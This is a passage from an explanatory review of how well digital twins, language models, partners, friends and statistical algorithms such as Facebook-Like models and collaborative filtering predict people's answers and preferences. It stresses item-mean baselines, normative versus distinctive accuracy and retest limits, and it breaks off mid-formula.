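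A predictor that loses to the item-mean baseline may therefore still contain information about individuals. In Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, twins' answers correlated about 0.2 with those of their human counterparts. To beat the baseline at that correlation, predictions should vary less than 40% as widely as the human answers. Ahn and colleagues found a median of 63% for most of the same questions, which helps to explain why the baseline did better. Shrinking each prediction towards the average would probably make such twins more accurate without new information about individuals, although doing it well requires some human answers to estimate the average and how far to shrink.

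### Normative and distinctive accuracy

Personality researchers often compare whole profiles, meaning a person's scores on many traits at once. The difficulty, described in *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008), is that most people's profiles resemble the average profile, and so resemble one another. Suppose a stranger gives Ruth the ratings of an average person, and a friend rates her from experience, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

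| Trait | Average person | Ruth's own rating | Stranger | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Creative | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Shy | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Careless | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The stranger's ratings correlate 0.90 with Ruth's, and the friend's correlate 0.91, so the two look equally well informed. Subtracting the average person's ratings from everyone's shows the difference between them. Ruth is 1 point below average on friendliness, 1 point above on shyness and average on the other two. The friend's deviations from the average correlate 0.82 with Ruth's, while the stranger's are all zero because the stranger's ratings are the same as the average person's.

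Two profiles can agree because both resemble the average profile, which is called normative agreement, or because they deviate from it in similar ways, which is called distinctive agreement. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* warns that researchers easily misinterpret profile similarity if they don't separate the two.

Whether a rating counts as knowledge of one person or of people in general depends on which average a researcher subtracts. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* used Czech and Estonian ratings and computed separate averages for men and women under and over 30. With these separate averages, rating a young man like a typical young man adds nothing to distinctive agreement. With one average for the whole sample, the same rating would count as distinctive whenever young men differ from everybody else. A predictor can therefore achieve some distinctive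 accuracy by knowing only which group a person belongs to.

The Social Accuracy Model, developed by the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz, estimates both kinds of accuracy in one regression. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, used it to study first impressions. In their study, 547 students met in small groups, talked in pairs for two or three minutes and rated each other on 24 statements about personality and intelligence. The basic equation is:

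Y_pti = β0_pt + β1_pt·N_i + β2_pt·D_ti + ε_pti

Y_pti is the rating that predictor p gives target t on statement i. N_i is the average person's self-rating on that statement, and D_ti is the target's self-rating minus that average. The intercept β0 reflects how high the predictor's ratings are overall, and ε is the part of the rating that the equation doesn't explain.

The slope β1 measures normative accuracy, and β2 measures distinctive accuracy. An item-mean baseline has a β1 of 1 and a β2 of 0, while a perfect predictor has 1 for both. If β2 is 0.2 and Ruth rates herself two points shyer than the average person does, the predictor will tend to rate her 0.4 points shyer than it would rate an average person. A slope also depends on how widely the predictions spread. A predictor that halved every deviation from the average would have a β2 of only 0.5, even though it ranked everyone perfectly.

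Both slopes can vary between predictors, between targets and between pairs. The model can therefore show that one student is a good judge of people in general, or that another is easy for anyone to read.

Normative accuracy is harder to interpret than distinctive accuracy, because people mostly describe themselves in flattering terms. Someone who thinks well of everybody will match the average profile without knowing what people are like. Tissera and colleagues therefore extended the model by adding ratings of how desirable each trait is, which separates a favourable impression from knowledge of the average person. Students who found a partner especially attractive formed a more favourable impression of that partner. If other students found the partner less attractive, the impression was also less accurate about how the partner differed from the average person.

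The two kinds of accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* tests a theory which predicts that people who try hard to be accurate will rely more on what is particular to the person they are judging and less on what people are usually like. Their distinctive accuracy should therefore rise while their normative accuracy falls. A single score for overall agreement could fail to show either change.

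### Which measures the average answer can inflate

Studies of digital twins and similar systems mostly use the following six measures.

| Measure | How researchers compute it | Can an average answer score well? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of answers predicted exactly | Yes, especially the most common answer |
| Normalized accuracy | 100 minus the average gap on a 0–100 scale | Yes |
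| Accuracy divided by retest agreement | Predictor's accuracy over people's accuracy in repeating their own answers | Yes |
| Correlation across questions | One person at a time, over many questions | Yes |
| Correlation across people | One question at a time, over many people | No |
| Squared correlation of deviations | All answers together, after removing item means | No |

Exact agreement can be high just because most people choose the same option. If 90% of people say yes, a predictor that always says yes is right 90% of the time. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Kinzinger and Hartmann in which a language model with no information about the respondents got many answers right because the questions had one dominant answer.

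Random guessing also produces a high normalized accuracy. On Peng and colleagues' questions it scored 62.9, compared with 74.8 for the digital twins. If real answers are spread evenly over the scale, always choosing the bottom scores 50 and always choosing the midpoint scores 75.

Normalized accuracy can also barely rise when knowledge of individuals improves a lot. In Peng and colleagues' studies, one measure was how much people felt they lacked control. Twins built only from demographics scored 89.2 on it and twins built from detailed questionnaires scored 90.7, while the correlation across people rose from 0.11 to 0.56. The questionnaire-based twins were much better at identifying who felt least in control, but the average error was already small with demographics alone, so it could not fall much.

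Dividing accuracy by retest agreement changes the scale but does not separate knowledge of one person from knowledge of people in general. When Ahn and colleagues rescored the twins that Toubia and colleagues had built, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while a baseline that predicted the mean answer to each item reached 92.6%.

A predictor can get a high correlation across questions just by knowing which questions tend to get higher answers, as with the personality traits in Park and colleagues' study. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of Peng's data, predicting each question's average answer gave an average within-person correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4.1 with a full persona. Peng and colleagues note that Park's interview study reported higher correlations than their own partly because it computed them across questions, while they computed them across people.

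A correlation across people on one question removes this advantage, because the baseline predicts the same answer for everyone. But a correlation over few people is unreliable. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* makes this point about studies in which judges rated only three or six targets, where a single unusual person can change the result.

The squared correlation of deviations, which Ahn and colleagues call de-meaned R², avoids the problem of small numbers by pooling all people and questions. They subtract the average human answer to each question from both the actual answers and the predictions, then square the correlation between the remainders. Because they subtract the human average from the predictions too, a model loses some of its score if it misjudges the average answer to a question. GPT-4.1 with a full persona scored 4.4% by this method and 5.7% when they subtracted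 the model's own average from its predictions instead. Squaring also hides the sign, so a predictor that reversed every person's deviations would score as well as one that got them all right. Like any correlation, de-meaned R² should be reported with a measure of error.

Ahn and colleagues also checked whether even a score of 4.4% reflected anything about individuals. They assigned each participant the predictions made for someone else in the same study and repeated this 10,000 times. The score never rose above 0.04%, so the model's original predictions did contain a little information about individuals.

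### How accurate a perfect predictor could be

A predictor that knows people's settled views can match their answers more often than their own second answers do. Its correlation with their answers can also be higher than the correlation between their first and second answers, up to a limit that depends on how consistently they answer.

Take one question and subtract its average from everyone's answers. What remains for each person is a deviation with two parts:

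deviation = stable part + noise

Let S be the variance of the stable part (the square of its standard deviation) and N the variance of the noise. When people answer again a month later, the stable part is the same but the noise is new. The two deviations have only the stable part in common, so their covariance is S, while each has a total variance of S + N. The correlation between the two occasions is therefore:

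r = S / (S + N)

Now imagine a predictor that knows everyone's stable part exactly. Its predictions have a variance of S, and their covariance with the answers is also S. Its correlation with the answers is:

S / √(S × (S + N)) = √(S / (S + N)) = √r

The squared correlation can therefore reach r, and the correlation itself can reach √r. In the data that Toubia and colleagues collected, r was 0.61, so the limit for a correlation is about 0.78. A person's earlier answer correlates with their later one at only 0.61, or 0.37 when squared, because both answers contain noise. A perfect predictor's correlation is lowered only by the noise in the answer it predicts.

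A predictor could get closer to the limit by averaging several earlier answers to the same question, which partly cancels their noise. With r at 0.61, the average of two earlier answers would correlate 0.68 with a new one, and the average of four would correlate 0.73. A predictor could also approach the limit without an earlier answer to that question, if other information about the person revealed the same stable view.

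Some studies divide a predictor's correlation by r, on the assumption that no predictor can do better than people's consistency with themselves. A perfect predictor would then score 1.28, or 128%. Dividing by √r instead estimates how well the predictions match people's stable views. This is a form of what the psychologist David Kenny's glossary calls correction for attenuation, an allowance for measurement error. If r were also 0.61 for Peng and colleagues' questions, the correction would raise the twins' correlation only from about 0.20 to 0.25, so noise in people's answers would explain little of the twins' low score.

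The limit of √r holds only if the noise is unrelated to the prediction. Suppose Ruth answers on the morning after a widely reported crime and is harsher about immigration than usual. In two surveys a month apart, this would appear as noise, but a system given the same news could partly predict it and might exceed the limit. Noise that carries over from one survey to the next makes r too high, and therefore the limit too. This can happen if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

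The derivation also assumes that answers are equally reliable on both occasions. Suppose the stable part makes up 50% of the variance the first time, when people are rushed, and 75% the second time, when they answer carefully. The retest correlation is the square root of 0.50 × 0.75, which is again 0.61. But the true limit on predicting the answers is 0.71 for the rushed ones and 0.87 for the careful ones, and the retest correlation alone isn't enough to calculate either limit.

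Finally, a value of r applies only to the questions and the interval used to measure it. Peng and colleagues asked each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that the answers were as stable as the ones Toubia and colleagues had collected twice. The participants came from the same pool, but the questions were different, and people may be much more settled about some subjects than others.

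## How well partners, friends and family predict a person's preferences

Couples are an obvious benchmark for AI systems that predict a person's preferences, because partners have had years to learn each other's settled tastes. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) tested 58 couples. The 38 younger couples were about 24 years old and had been together for two years on average. The 20 older couples were about 69 and had been together for almost 41 years. Everyone rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale from "don't like it at all" to "like it very much", then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers picked unusual items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that participants couldn't just remember what their partner had said about them.

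### Couples against the most popular answer

The table gives the share of ratings that each method got exactly right.

| Method | All couples | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Copying one's own rating | 34.5% | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Partner's prediction | 40.2% | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Most popular rating of each item | 39.9% | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Target's own rating 6–8 weeks later | 53.1% | 55.0% | 49.9% |

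Partners predicted ratings much more accurately than random guessing, but almost exactly as accurately as a rule that predicts each item's most popular rating for everyone. When the rule instead used the most popular rating within each age group, younger partners beat it by less than two points and older partners did nearly eight points worse.

The rule has an advantage over a partner because it uses everybody's ratings, while a partner has to guess which rating is most popular, and people do this badly. In a second session, participants predicted how an average person of their partner's age and sex would rate each item, and the younger participants named the most popular rating for only 33.4% of items. If they had predicted those same ratings for their partners, they would have been right about 27% of the time, assuming the three less popular ratings were equally common, and somewhat more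 often if their wrong guesses were near misses. They were actually right 42.2% of the time, so they probably did know something about their partners, but that knowledge helped them no more than knowing how a few dozen strangers had rated the same dishes would have.

The couples correctly predicted their partners' preferences for 45.8% of the dishes, 41.5% of the films and 33.1% of the kitchens; chance was 25% for each. They were better at predicting strong preferences (43.8%) than weak ones (37.7%), and better at predicting ratings that their partner repeated weeks later (45.5%) than ratings that changed (34.0%).

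Participants were poor judges of their own accuracy. They estimated that they had predicted 61.7% of their partner's ratings correctly, which is more than the partners themselves reproduced when they rated a second time. Older participants were less accurate than younger ones but just as confident. Older women estimated their accuracy at 69.3% and older men estimated theirs at 55.5%, although the two groups were equally accurate.

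People also overestimate how well others know them. Participants expected their partner to predict 63.9% of their ratings correctly. Gershoff and Johar (2006), in *Do You Know Me?*, found that people overestimate how well their friends, especially close ones, know their taste in films. This matters most when someone else has to choose for a person, as relatives do for a patient who can't speak, because neither side has a reason to check how well one knows the other's preferences.

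### Longer relationships and everyday food

The older couples' low score doesn't show that partners forget each other's tastes, because nobody followed the same couples for 40 years. The two groups also differed in age and generation. People who married in the 1960s may have been worse at predicting their partners' tastes from the start, and some of the older participants may have had poorer hearing or memory.

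A much larger study, *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018), found a slight effect in the opposite direction. It used a representative German panel of 1,427 couples, who had been together for 29 years on average. The partners in each couple rated six common foods from a list of 18, such as honey, peanuts and liquorice, on a scale of 1 to 7, and predicted each other's ratings. Couples who had been together 30 years longer had an average error only about 0.15 points smaller. Age made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the length of the relationship.

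The panel study suggests that the earlier sample was small and unrepresentative, that its dishes were exotic, and that new couples may be unusually attentive. Couples who never learned each other's tastes may also have separated before they could be counted among the long-term couples. Neither study can rule that out, so the safest reading is that decades of living together make little difference to how well partners predict each other's preferences.

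The average error in the panel was 1.06 points, an accuracy of about 82 on the normalized scale. Random guesses would miss by 1.7 to 3 points on average, depending on the true rating. But the study doesn't report how accurate predicting the same rating for everyone would have been, and for some foods that would have been hard to beat. Tofu sausage had an average rating of 1.9, so predicting a 1 for everyone would miss by 0.9 points on average. Sliced apples averaged 5.8, so predicting a 7 would miss by 1.2.

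The panel is more useful for showing which tastes partners get right. With the other factors held constant:

- each extra point of liking reduced the error by 0.06
- each point further from the middle of the scale reduced it by 0.23
- each point by which the person's rating differed from the average rating of that food increased it by 0.12
- each point of difference between the two partners' own ratings increased it by 0.21

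Partners therefore do best with strong likes that most people share. They are less accurate about unusual tastes, but they don't miss them entirely. A baseline that predicts the average rating for each item is off by one more point for every point that a person differs from that average. The partners' error grew much more slowly and stayed close to one point overall.

### General and specific knowledge

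A wife may know that her husband dislikes romantic comedies and that he loves one of them. In *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015) call the first kind of knowledge general and the second specific. They argue that remembering a general tendency and its exceptions takes less memory than remembering every preference separately.

They use a measure from information theory, in which an event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information, so rare events are more informative than common ones. In their study of 199 newlywed Dutch couples, people said they would order 66% of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Learning that someone would order a dish therefore gave about 0.6 bits of information, and learning that they would refuse it gave about 1.6 bits. If partners remember the most informative facts, they should know more about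 each other's dislikes than likes.

The newlyweds correctly identified 78% of the dishes their partner liked and 62% of those the partner disliked. But a predictor who knows nothing about the partner can also do better on likes than on dislikes, by guessing "likes" more often. Suppose Ruth likes 90 dishes out of 100 and a stranger picks 60 at random as the ones she likes. On average, the stranger correctly identifies 54 of her 90 likes (60%) and 4 of her 10 dislikes (40%).

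To correct for this, Pollmann and Scheibehenne divided the number of correct predictions by the number to expect from chance:

expected correct likes = predicted likes × actual likes / number of items

The stranger's expected number is 60 × 90 / 100 = 54, which equals the number found, so the ratio is 1. The newlyweds' ratios averaged 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for dislikes. In a reanalysis of the 58 couples' ratings of kitchens, most of which participants disliked, the ratio was instead higher for likes. Pollmann and Scheibehenne conclude that partners have more specific knowledge of rare preferences, whether likes or dislikes.

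The ratios support that conclusion less than they seem to, because any predictor that beats chance will have a higher ratio for whichever preference is rarer. If the numbers of predicted and actual likes stay the same, each additional like predicted correctly replaces a dislike mistaken for a like, so one more dislike is predicted correctly too. The newlyweds correctly predicted 6.19 likes, compared with 5.02 expected by chance, and 2.64 dislikes, compared with 1.49. Both results are about 1.2 dishes above chance, but 1.2 is a larger fraction of 1.49 than of 5.02.

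Other findings are better evidence that people remember exceptions. Pollmann and Scheibehenne cite a 1996 experiment by West in which people learning someone's taste in quilt patterns paid more attention to rare preferences. Among the newlyweds, those who hardly ever cooked dinner were 30 points better at predicting their partner's likes than dislikes. The gap was 11 points for those who cooked most nights, presumably because their partners tell them when they dislike a dish.

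The ratio also partly reflects knowledge of people in general, because it corrects for how many dishes people like but not for which ones. Someone who knew what most diners order, but nothing about their partner in particular, would still score above 1. In Cronbach's terms, the ratio mixes stereotype accuracy with differential accuracy.

The next table makes a simpler comparison, using counts reported by Pollmann and Scheibehenne. The "one answer" column shows how well you would do by predicting the more common answer in a group, "likes" or "dislikes", for every item in it.

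| What couples predicted | Partner | Chance | One answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant dishes (199 couples) | 74% | 54% | 66% |
| Cuisines (20 couples) | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Holidays (20 couples) | 84% | 60% | 74% |
| Well-known films (20 couples) | 72% | 51% | 60% |
| Unusual dishes (58 couples) | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| Unusual films (58 couples) | 69% | 50% | 53% |
| Kitchens (58 couples) | 58% | 51% | 59% |

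The highest scores are the weakest evidence of what partners know about each other. Couples were 84% accurate on cuisines, but they would have scored only four points lower by assuming that their partner liked everything. They were 69% accurate on unusual films, which is 16 points better than they would have scored by assuming that their partner disliked everything. For kitchens, they would have done slightly better by always answering "dislikes".

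Differences in how many things people like may also explain why studies of parents disagree. Pollmann and Scheibehenne mention a study of school lunches in which parents predicted their children's likes better than their dislikes, and a study of flavours that found the opposite.

### Projection

People predicting a partner's taste can start from their own, which is a valid cue whenever the two people are alike. Psychologists call this approach projection and have often treated it as a mistake.

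A person can predict their partner's rating of a dish by starting from the average rating and adding a fraction of the difference between their own rating and that average. If the two partners' deviations from the average are equally spread out, the best fraction is the correlation between those deviations. When the correlation is weak, the prediction should therefore stay close to the average.

When the correlation between partners is 0.3, projecting 30% of one's own deviation from the item mean makes the average squared error 9% smaller than the item-mean baseline's, while projecting all of it makes the error 40% larger. Some projection therefore helps even when partners are only slightly alike, but too much increases the error.

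People who don't know the average rating can also use their own tastes to predict someone else's, since most people share most popular tastes. Among the 58 couples, participants gave the same rating as their partner on 34.5% of items and the same rating as a random person of the other sex in their age group on 30.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants who used their own ratings as predictions would therefore have beaten chance by 9.5 percentage points for their partner and by 5.5 points, more than half as much, for a stranger.

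Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. He calculated how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes. Of those predicting consumers, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 24% of those predicting a spouse and 16% of those predicting fellow students. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Hoch's explanation is that people have trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently, so moving away from their own view often makes the prediction worse. A year earlier, Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale had similarly described spouses as predicting each other's preferences by starting from their own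 and then adjusting.

Older participants projected their own preferences onto their partners too often. They predicted that their partner would give the same rating they did on 50.9% of items, but the partners agreed on only 34.3%. Younger participants predicted their own rating on 44.4% of items. When partners agreed, both age groups predicted correctly 56% to 58% of the time. When partners disagreed, younger participants were right 33.9% of the time and older participants 26.1%, barely above chance. The age gap in accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from items on which partners disagreed.

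Friends also overestimate how much they agree about politics. *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks*, by Goel, Mason and Watts, describes a 2008 Facebook survey that collected people's answers to 47 yes-or-no political questions and their guesses about their friends' answers. Most participants were liberal, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the results for a question that split the sample evenly. Friends would agree on it 67% of the time but believe they agreed 78% of the time. Their guesses would be right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 67% for always guessing that the friend agrees.

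Friends guessed each other's views correctly about 90% of the time when they agreed, but only 41% of the time when they disagreed, a difference that an average doesn't show. If Ruth supports deportations and her friend opposes them, the friend will probably guess her view wrong. Even close friends who talked about politics noticed only 46% of their disagreements.

Projection explains only part of how people predict their friends' views. If people only projected, those with unpopular views would expect as much agreement as everyone else. Goel and colleagues estimate that people expected 70% of their friends to agree with them when 40% of the sample shared their view, and 84% when 60% shared it. The real figures were 58% and 75%. People with unpopular views evidently knew that their friends were more likely to disagree, probably from what they knew about people like their friends, but they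 didn't adjust enough.

### Information that partners miss or don't use

People withhold some of the information that friends and family need to predict their views. Cowan and Baldassarri (2018), in *It could turn ugly*, found that Americans keep their political views from the people they disagree with. In Funder's terms, the cue is relevant but least available to the friends who most need it. If Ruth expects an argument about deportation, for example, she may change the subject.

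Partners can also fail to use relevant information they have. In *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) gave people feedback about a target's attitudes to specific products. When the target was familiar, the predictors took in the feedback and changed how much they projected their own attitudes. But they still based their predictions on older knowledge of the person that was less relevant to the product, so familiarity could make them less accurate.

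That finding helps explain why couples are so confident about each other's preferences. A husband who has believed for ten years that his wife likes plain food decides whether she will like a new dish before she says anything about it, and nothing prompts him to reconsider.

Trying harder to imagine another person's view does not reliably make predictions of it more accurate. After 25 experiments, Eyal, Steffel and Epley concluded in *Perspective Mistaking* that people come to understand someone else accurately by learning that person's view, for instance by asking, rather than by imagining themselves in that person's place.

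### What acquaintance adds

Knowing a person helps in predicting their preferences in some cases. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd cite earlier work in which people predicted their partner's or roommate's preferences for activities such as board games and cleaning. The predictions correlated with the actual preferences at 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates. When spouses predicted each other's judgments of new product ideas, the correlation was only 0.27. Scheibehenne and colleagues give no baseline for these figures, and some of the correlation may come from knowing which activities most people enjoy.

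On an evenly split political question, close friends who discussed politics guessed each other's answers correctly 79% of the time, compared with 68% for casual acquaintances who did not. But close friends also agreed with each other more often, 73% of the time against 62%. In both groups, guesses were only six points more accurate than assuming the other person agreed. Close friends' greater similarity could therefore explain nearly all of their extra accuracy.

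A friend may be little more help than a stranger in predicting how much someone will enjoy something new. In *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), people predicting their own enjoyment trusted a friend's reaction more than a stranger's, and a friend's advice more than either. But the stranger's reaction was sometimes just as good a guide, and advice was sometimes no better than knowing how someone else had felt.

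### Partners and language models on the same questions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how well a language model and a person's friends or partner predict that person's answers to the same questions. Researchers have made such comparisons with older algorithms, on personality ratings and jokes, but a language model working from an interview is a different kind of predictor.

Two recent studies compared AI predictions with people's own answers, but neither tested the AI against friends or family. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but that other person was a stranger choosing for themselves. If 70% of people prefer one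 life, two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the more popular life matches 70% of people without knowing anything about them individually. In the other study, AI inferred personality from what people said or wrote, and researchers compared the results with people's ratings of themselves but not with the judgments of friends or family, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*.

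Whether a language model that has read a long interview with Ruth would predict her better than her husband or closest friend is still an open question, and comparing figures from separate studies doesn't settle it. The digital twins that Toubia and colleagues built scored 88% of retest agreement, while the couples scored 76% (40.2% divided by their retest agreement of 53.1%). But only the twins earned partial credit for near misses, so random guessing scores 72% on their measure and 47% on the couples'. The questions also differed, and the researchers who tested the couples had picked dishes and films that the couples were unlikely to have discussed.

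## Statistical algorithms that learn from digital traces and other people's ratings

Researchers have directly compared two kinds of algorithm with friends and partners, both older than today's language models. One estimates personality from digital traces, the records people leave when they use a website or a phone. The other, collaborative filtering, uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how someone will rate a film or a joke.

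### From Facebook Likes to personality scores

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted people's traits from their Facebook Likes, which are clicks that show approval of something, such as a band or a film. Their method begins with a table that has one row for each person and one column for each thing people liked. A cell contains 1 if the person liked that thing and 0 if not.

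The table had 55,000 columns, according to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, which is too many to give each column a reliable weight of its own. Kosinski and colleagues therefore reduced it to 100 components with singular value decomposition:

X ≈ U·S·Vᵀ

X is the table of Likes. V contains each Like's weight on each component, U contains each person's scores on the components, and S reflects how much each component contributes to reconstructing the table. Likes that tend to occur together end up in the same component. If people who like one jazz musician often like others, one component may represent a taste for jazz. Ruth and a stranger can then have similar scores on it even if they like different musicians.

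The next step is to regress people's questionnaire scores on the components, often with a penalty for large weights. To predict openness to new experiences, a penalized regression chooses the weights b that minimize:

Σ (openness − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b₁₀₀z₁₀₀)² + λ·Σ b²

The z's are a person's component scores. The first sum is the squared error over everyone in the training data. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Suppose only a few people score high on some component, and all of them happen to be very open. Without the penalty, the regression would give that component a large weight in predicting openness. The penalty keeps the weight small unless many people show the same pattern.

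Finally, researchers test the weights on people they left out of the fitting. Skipping this step can make an algorithm look much more accurate than it is. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists one study of 250 people that had no such test and reported correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 with the five main personality traits. Another study, of 18,177 people from the same data source, tested its algorithm on held-out people and reported correlations of 0.31 to 0.42. The smaller study also used more kinds of trace, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference.

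The correlations for Kosinski and colleagues' own algorithm ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness. They describe the openness result as close to the retest accuracy of a standard personality test, though retest accuracy isn't an upper limit.

The same steps can predict a judgment, such as Ruth's view on deportation. A researcher would train a supervised model on other people's answers to the deportation question instead of their openness scores. Kosinski and colleagues came closest to this with an algorithm that could tell Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases.

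### Likes against friends and family

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is the best-known comparison of such an algorithm with human judges. The study used the Facebook Likes of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The algorithm's estimates had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for estimates by their Facebook friends.

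Accuracy grew with the number of Likes. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* gives the number that the algorithm needed to do better than each kind of judge:

| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average Facebook user had about 227 Likes at the time, enough to beat a parent but not a spouse.

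A reviewer who assessed the paper before publication interpreted its results more cautiously in Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* The reviewer wrote that if someone considers themselves above average on a trait, a friend will agree 74.5% of the time and the algorithm 78% of the time. Those percentages come from a shortcut that adds half the correlation to 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correct figures are about 66% and 69%, so the algorithm's lead is less than three percentage points.

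The friends and the algorithm also contributed different information. Friends' judgments still correlated 0.42 with people's own scores after controlling for the algorithm's estimates, and the algorithm's estimates correlated 0.38 with those scores after controlling for the friends' judgments. A combination of the two should therefore predict better than either alone.

It is odd that friends do better on this measure, because the algorithm would have kept its lead if its correlation of 0.56 and the friends' 0.49 had come from the same people and the same analysis. Marengo and Montag list lower correlations for the algorithm in the same study, averaging 0.43 across the five traits in a sample of 1,919 people. The figures of 0.56 and 0.49 probably come from a different sample or include a correction for measurement error.

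Even if the algorithm's lead over friends is real, the friends used a less precise questionnaire, with only ten items, about two per trait, while the target answered 100. Marking one statement a point too high raises a trait's average by half a point when the trait has two statements, but by only 0.05 when it has twenty. A short questionnaire can therefore understate how well a friend knows the target, unless the analysis corrects for its noise.

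The criterion, the target's self-description on a questionnaire, also favoured the algorithm. People choose their Likes publicly, and the reviewer for Hogan Assessments pointed out that both Likes and questionnaire answers reflect how people present themselves. The Likes were only weakly related to how others saw the person. If Ruth thinks of herself as adventurous, she may like pages about mountaineering and tick "adventurous" on the form, while friends who know that she spends every holiday at her sister's house may see her differently.

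Youyou and colleagues partly answer this objection. They checked the algorithm's estimates against outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and the estimates predicted some of these better than people's own personality scores did. But a Like can be evidence of an outcome without revealing anything about personality. Liking a politician's page, for example, directly indicates a political attitude, and an estimate built from Likes can include that information.

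The study's largest limitation here is that it tested predictions of personality traits rather than judgments. Ruth's spouse might be less accurate than an algorithm at rating her openness but still be better at predicting whether she would support more deportations.

### What the meta-analyses found

Across many studies, human judges do better than algorithms at judging personality. *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) combined 30 samples in which people judged 24,124 others. The estimated correlation between these judgments and self-reports ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The estimate for algorithms was 0.30, based on 534 results from 42 studies.

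This shows that the 2015 result from Youyou and colleagues is unusually favourable to computers, so claims that a computer knows people better than their friends do shouldn't rest on that result. The comparison doesn't refute it, because the human judges and the algorithms mostly assessed different people from different information. An average over 534 results also includes many algorithms with little data, so it is a poor guide to how well a good algorithm does with 300 Likes.

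Two other reviews also found modest accuracy. Settanni, Azucar and Marengo's *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* reports an average correlation of 0.34 for personality and 0.37 for psychological well-being, which includes depression, anxiety and life satisfaction. Marengo and Montag found the same correlation for personality in studies of Facebook alone. A correlation of 0.34 means that the predictions account for about 12% of the differences between people. Marengo and Montag conclude that the predictions may be useful for describing groups but aren't accurate enough to assess an individual. Both reviews found that predictions were more accurate when researchers combined several types of trace or added demographics.

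Which digital traces are valid predictors depends on the trait. Each of the first three rows below shows a single study from Marengo and Montag's collection. The last row gives averages over 21 studies, from *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023).

| Trace | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
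| Facebook Likes | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Words in Facebook posts | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Facebook activity counts | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Smartphone records | 0.23–0.25 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.23–0.25 |

Openness shows in what people like and write about, but hardly at all in how often they post or how many friends they have. Extraversion shows in almost every kind of digital trace, and call and text logs predict it better than other smartphone data, presumably because sociable people contact others more. Activity counts contain almost no information about agreeableness, since both kind and rude people can send many messages.

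The smartphone figures are probably too high. When a study reported only correlations for single features, such as the number of calls, Marengo and colleagues used the strongest one, and the strongest of many correlations is partly due to chance.

In *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality*, images that people posted on Twitter and Flickr predicted their personality better than images they liked, and profile pictures did worst. Posted images were especially good for predicting openness. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) concludes from two early contests between personality-prediction systems that spontaneous traces may also be better cues than material people produce on request.

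### Predicting a rating from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's judgment directly, without first estimating their personality. Suppose three people have rated films from 1 to 5, and the task is to predict how one of them, Ruth, would rate a car-chase film she hasn't seen.

| Person | Heist film | Car-chase film | Musical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 |
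| Ruth | 4.5 | ? | 2.5 |

The item-mean baseline predicts 3, the average of Ana's 4 and Ben's 2. But Ruth's ratings rise and fall with Ana's and are the reverse of Ben's, so she will probably like the car-chase film. Some versions of collaborative filtering find such similar users and average their ratings. Matrix factorization, a common alternative, describes every user and every film by a few numbers:

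predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u·q_i

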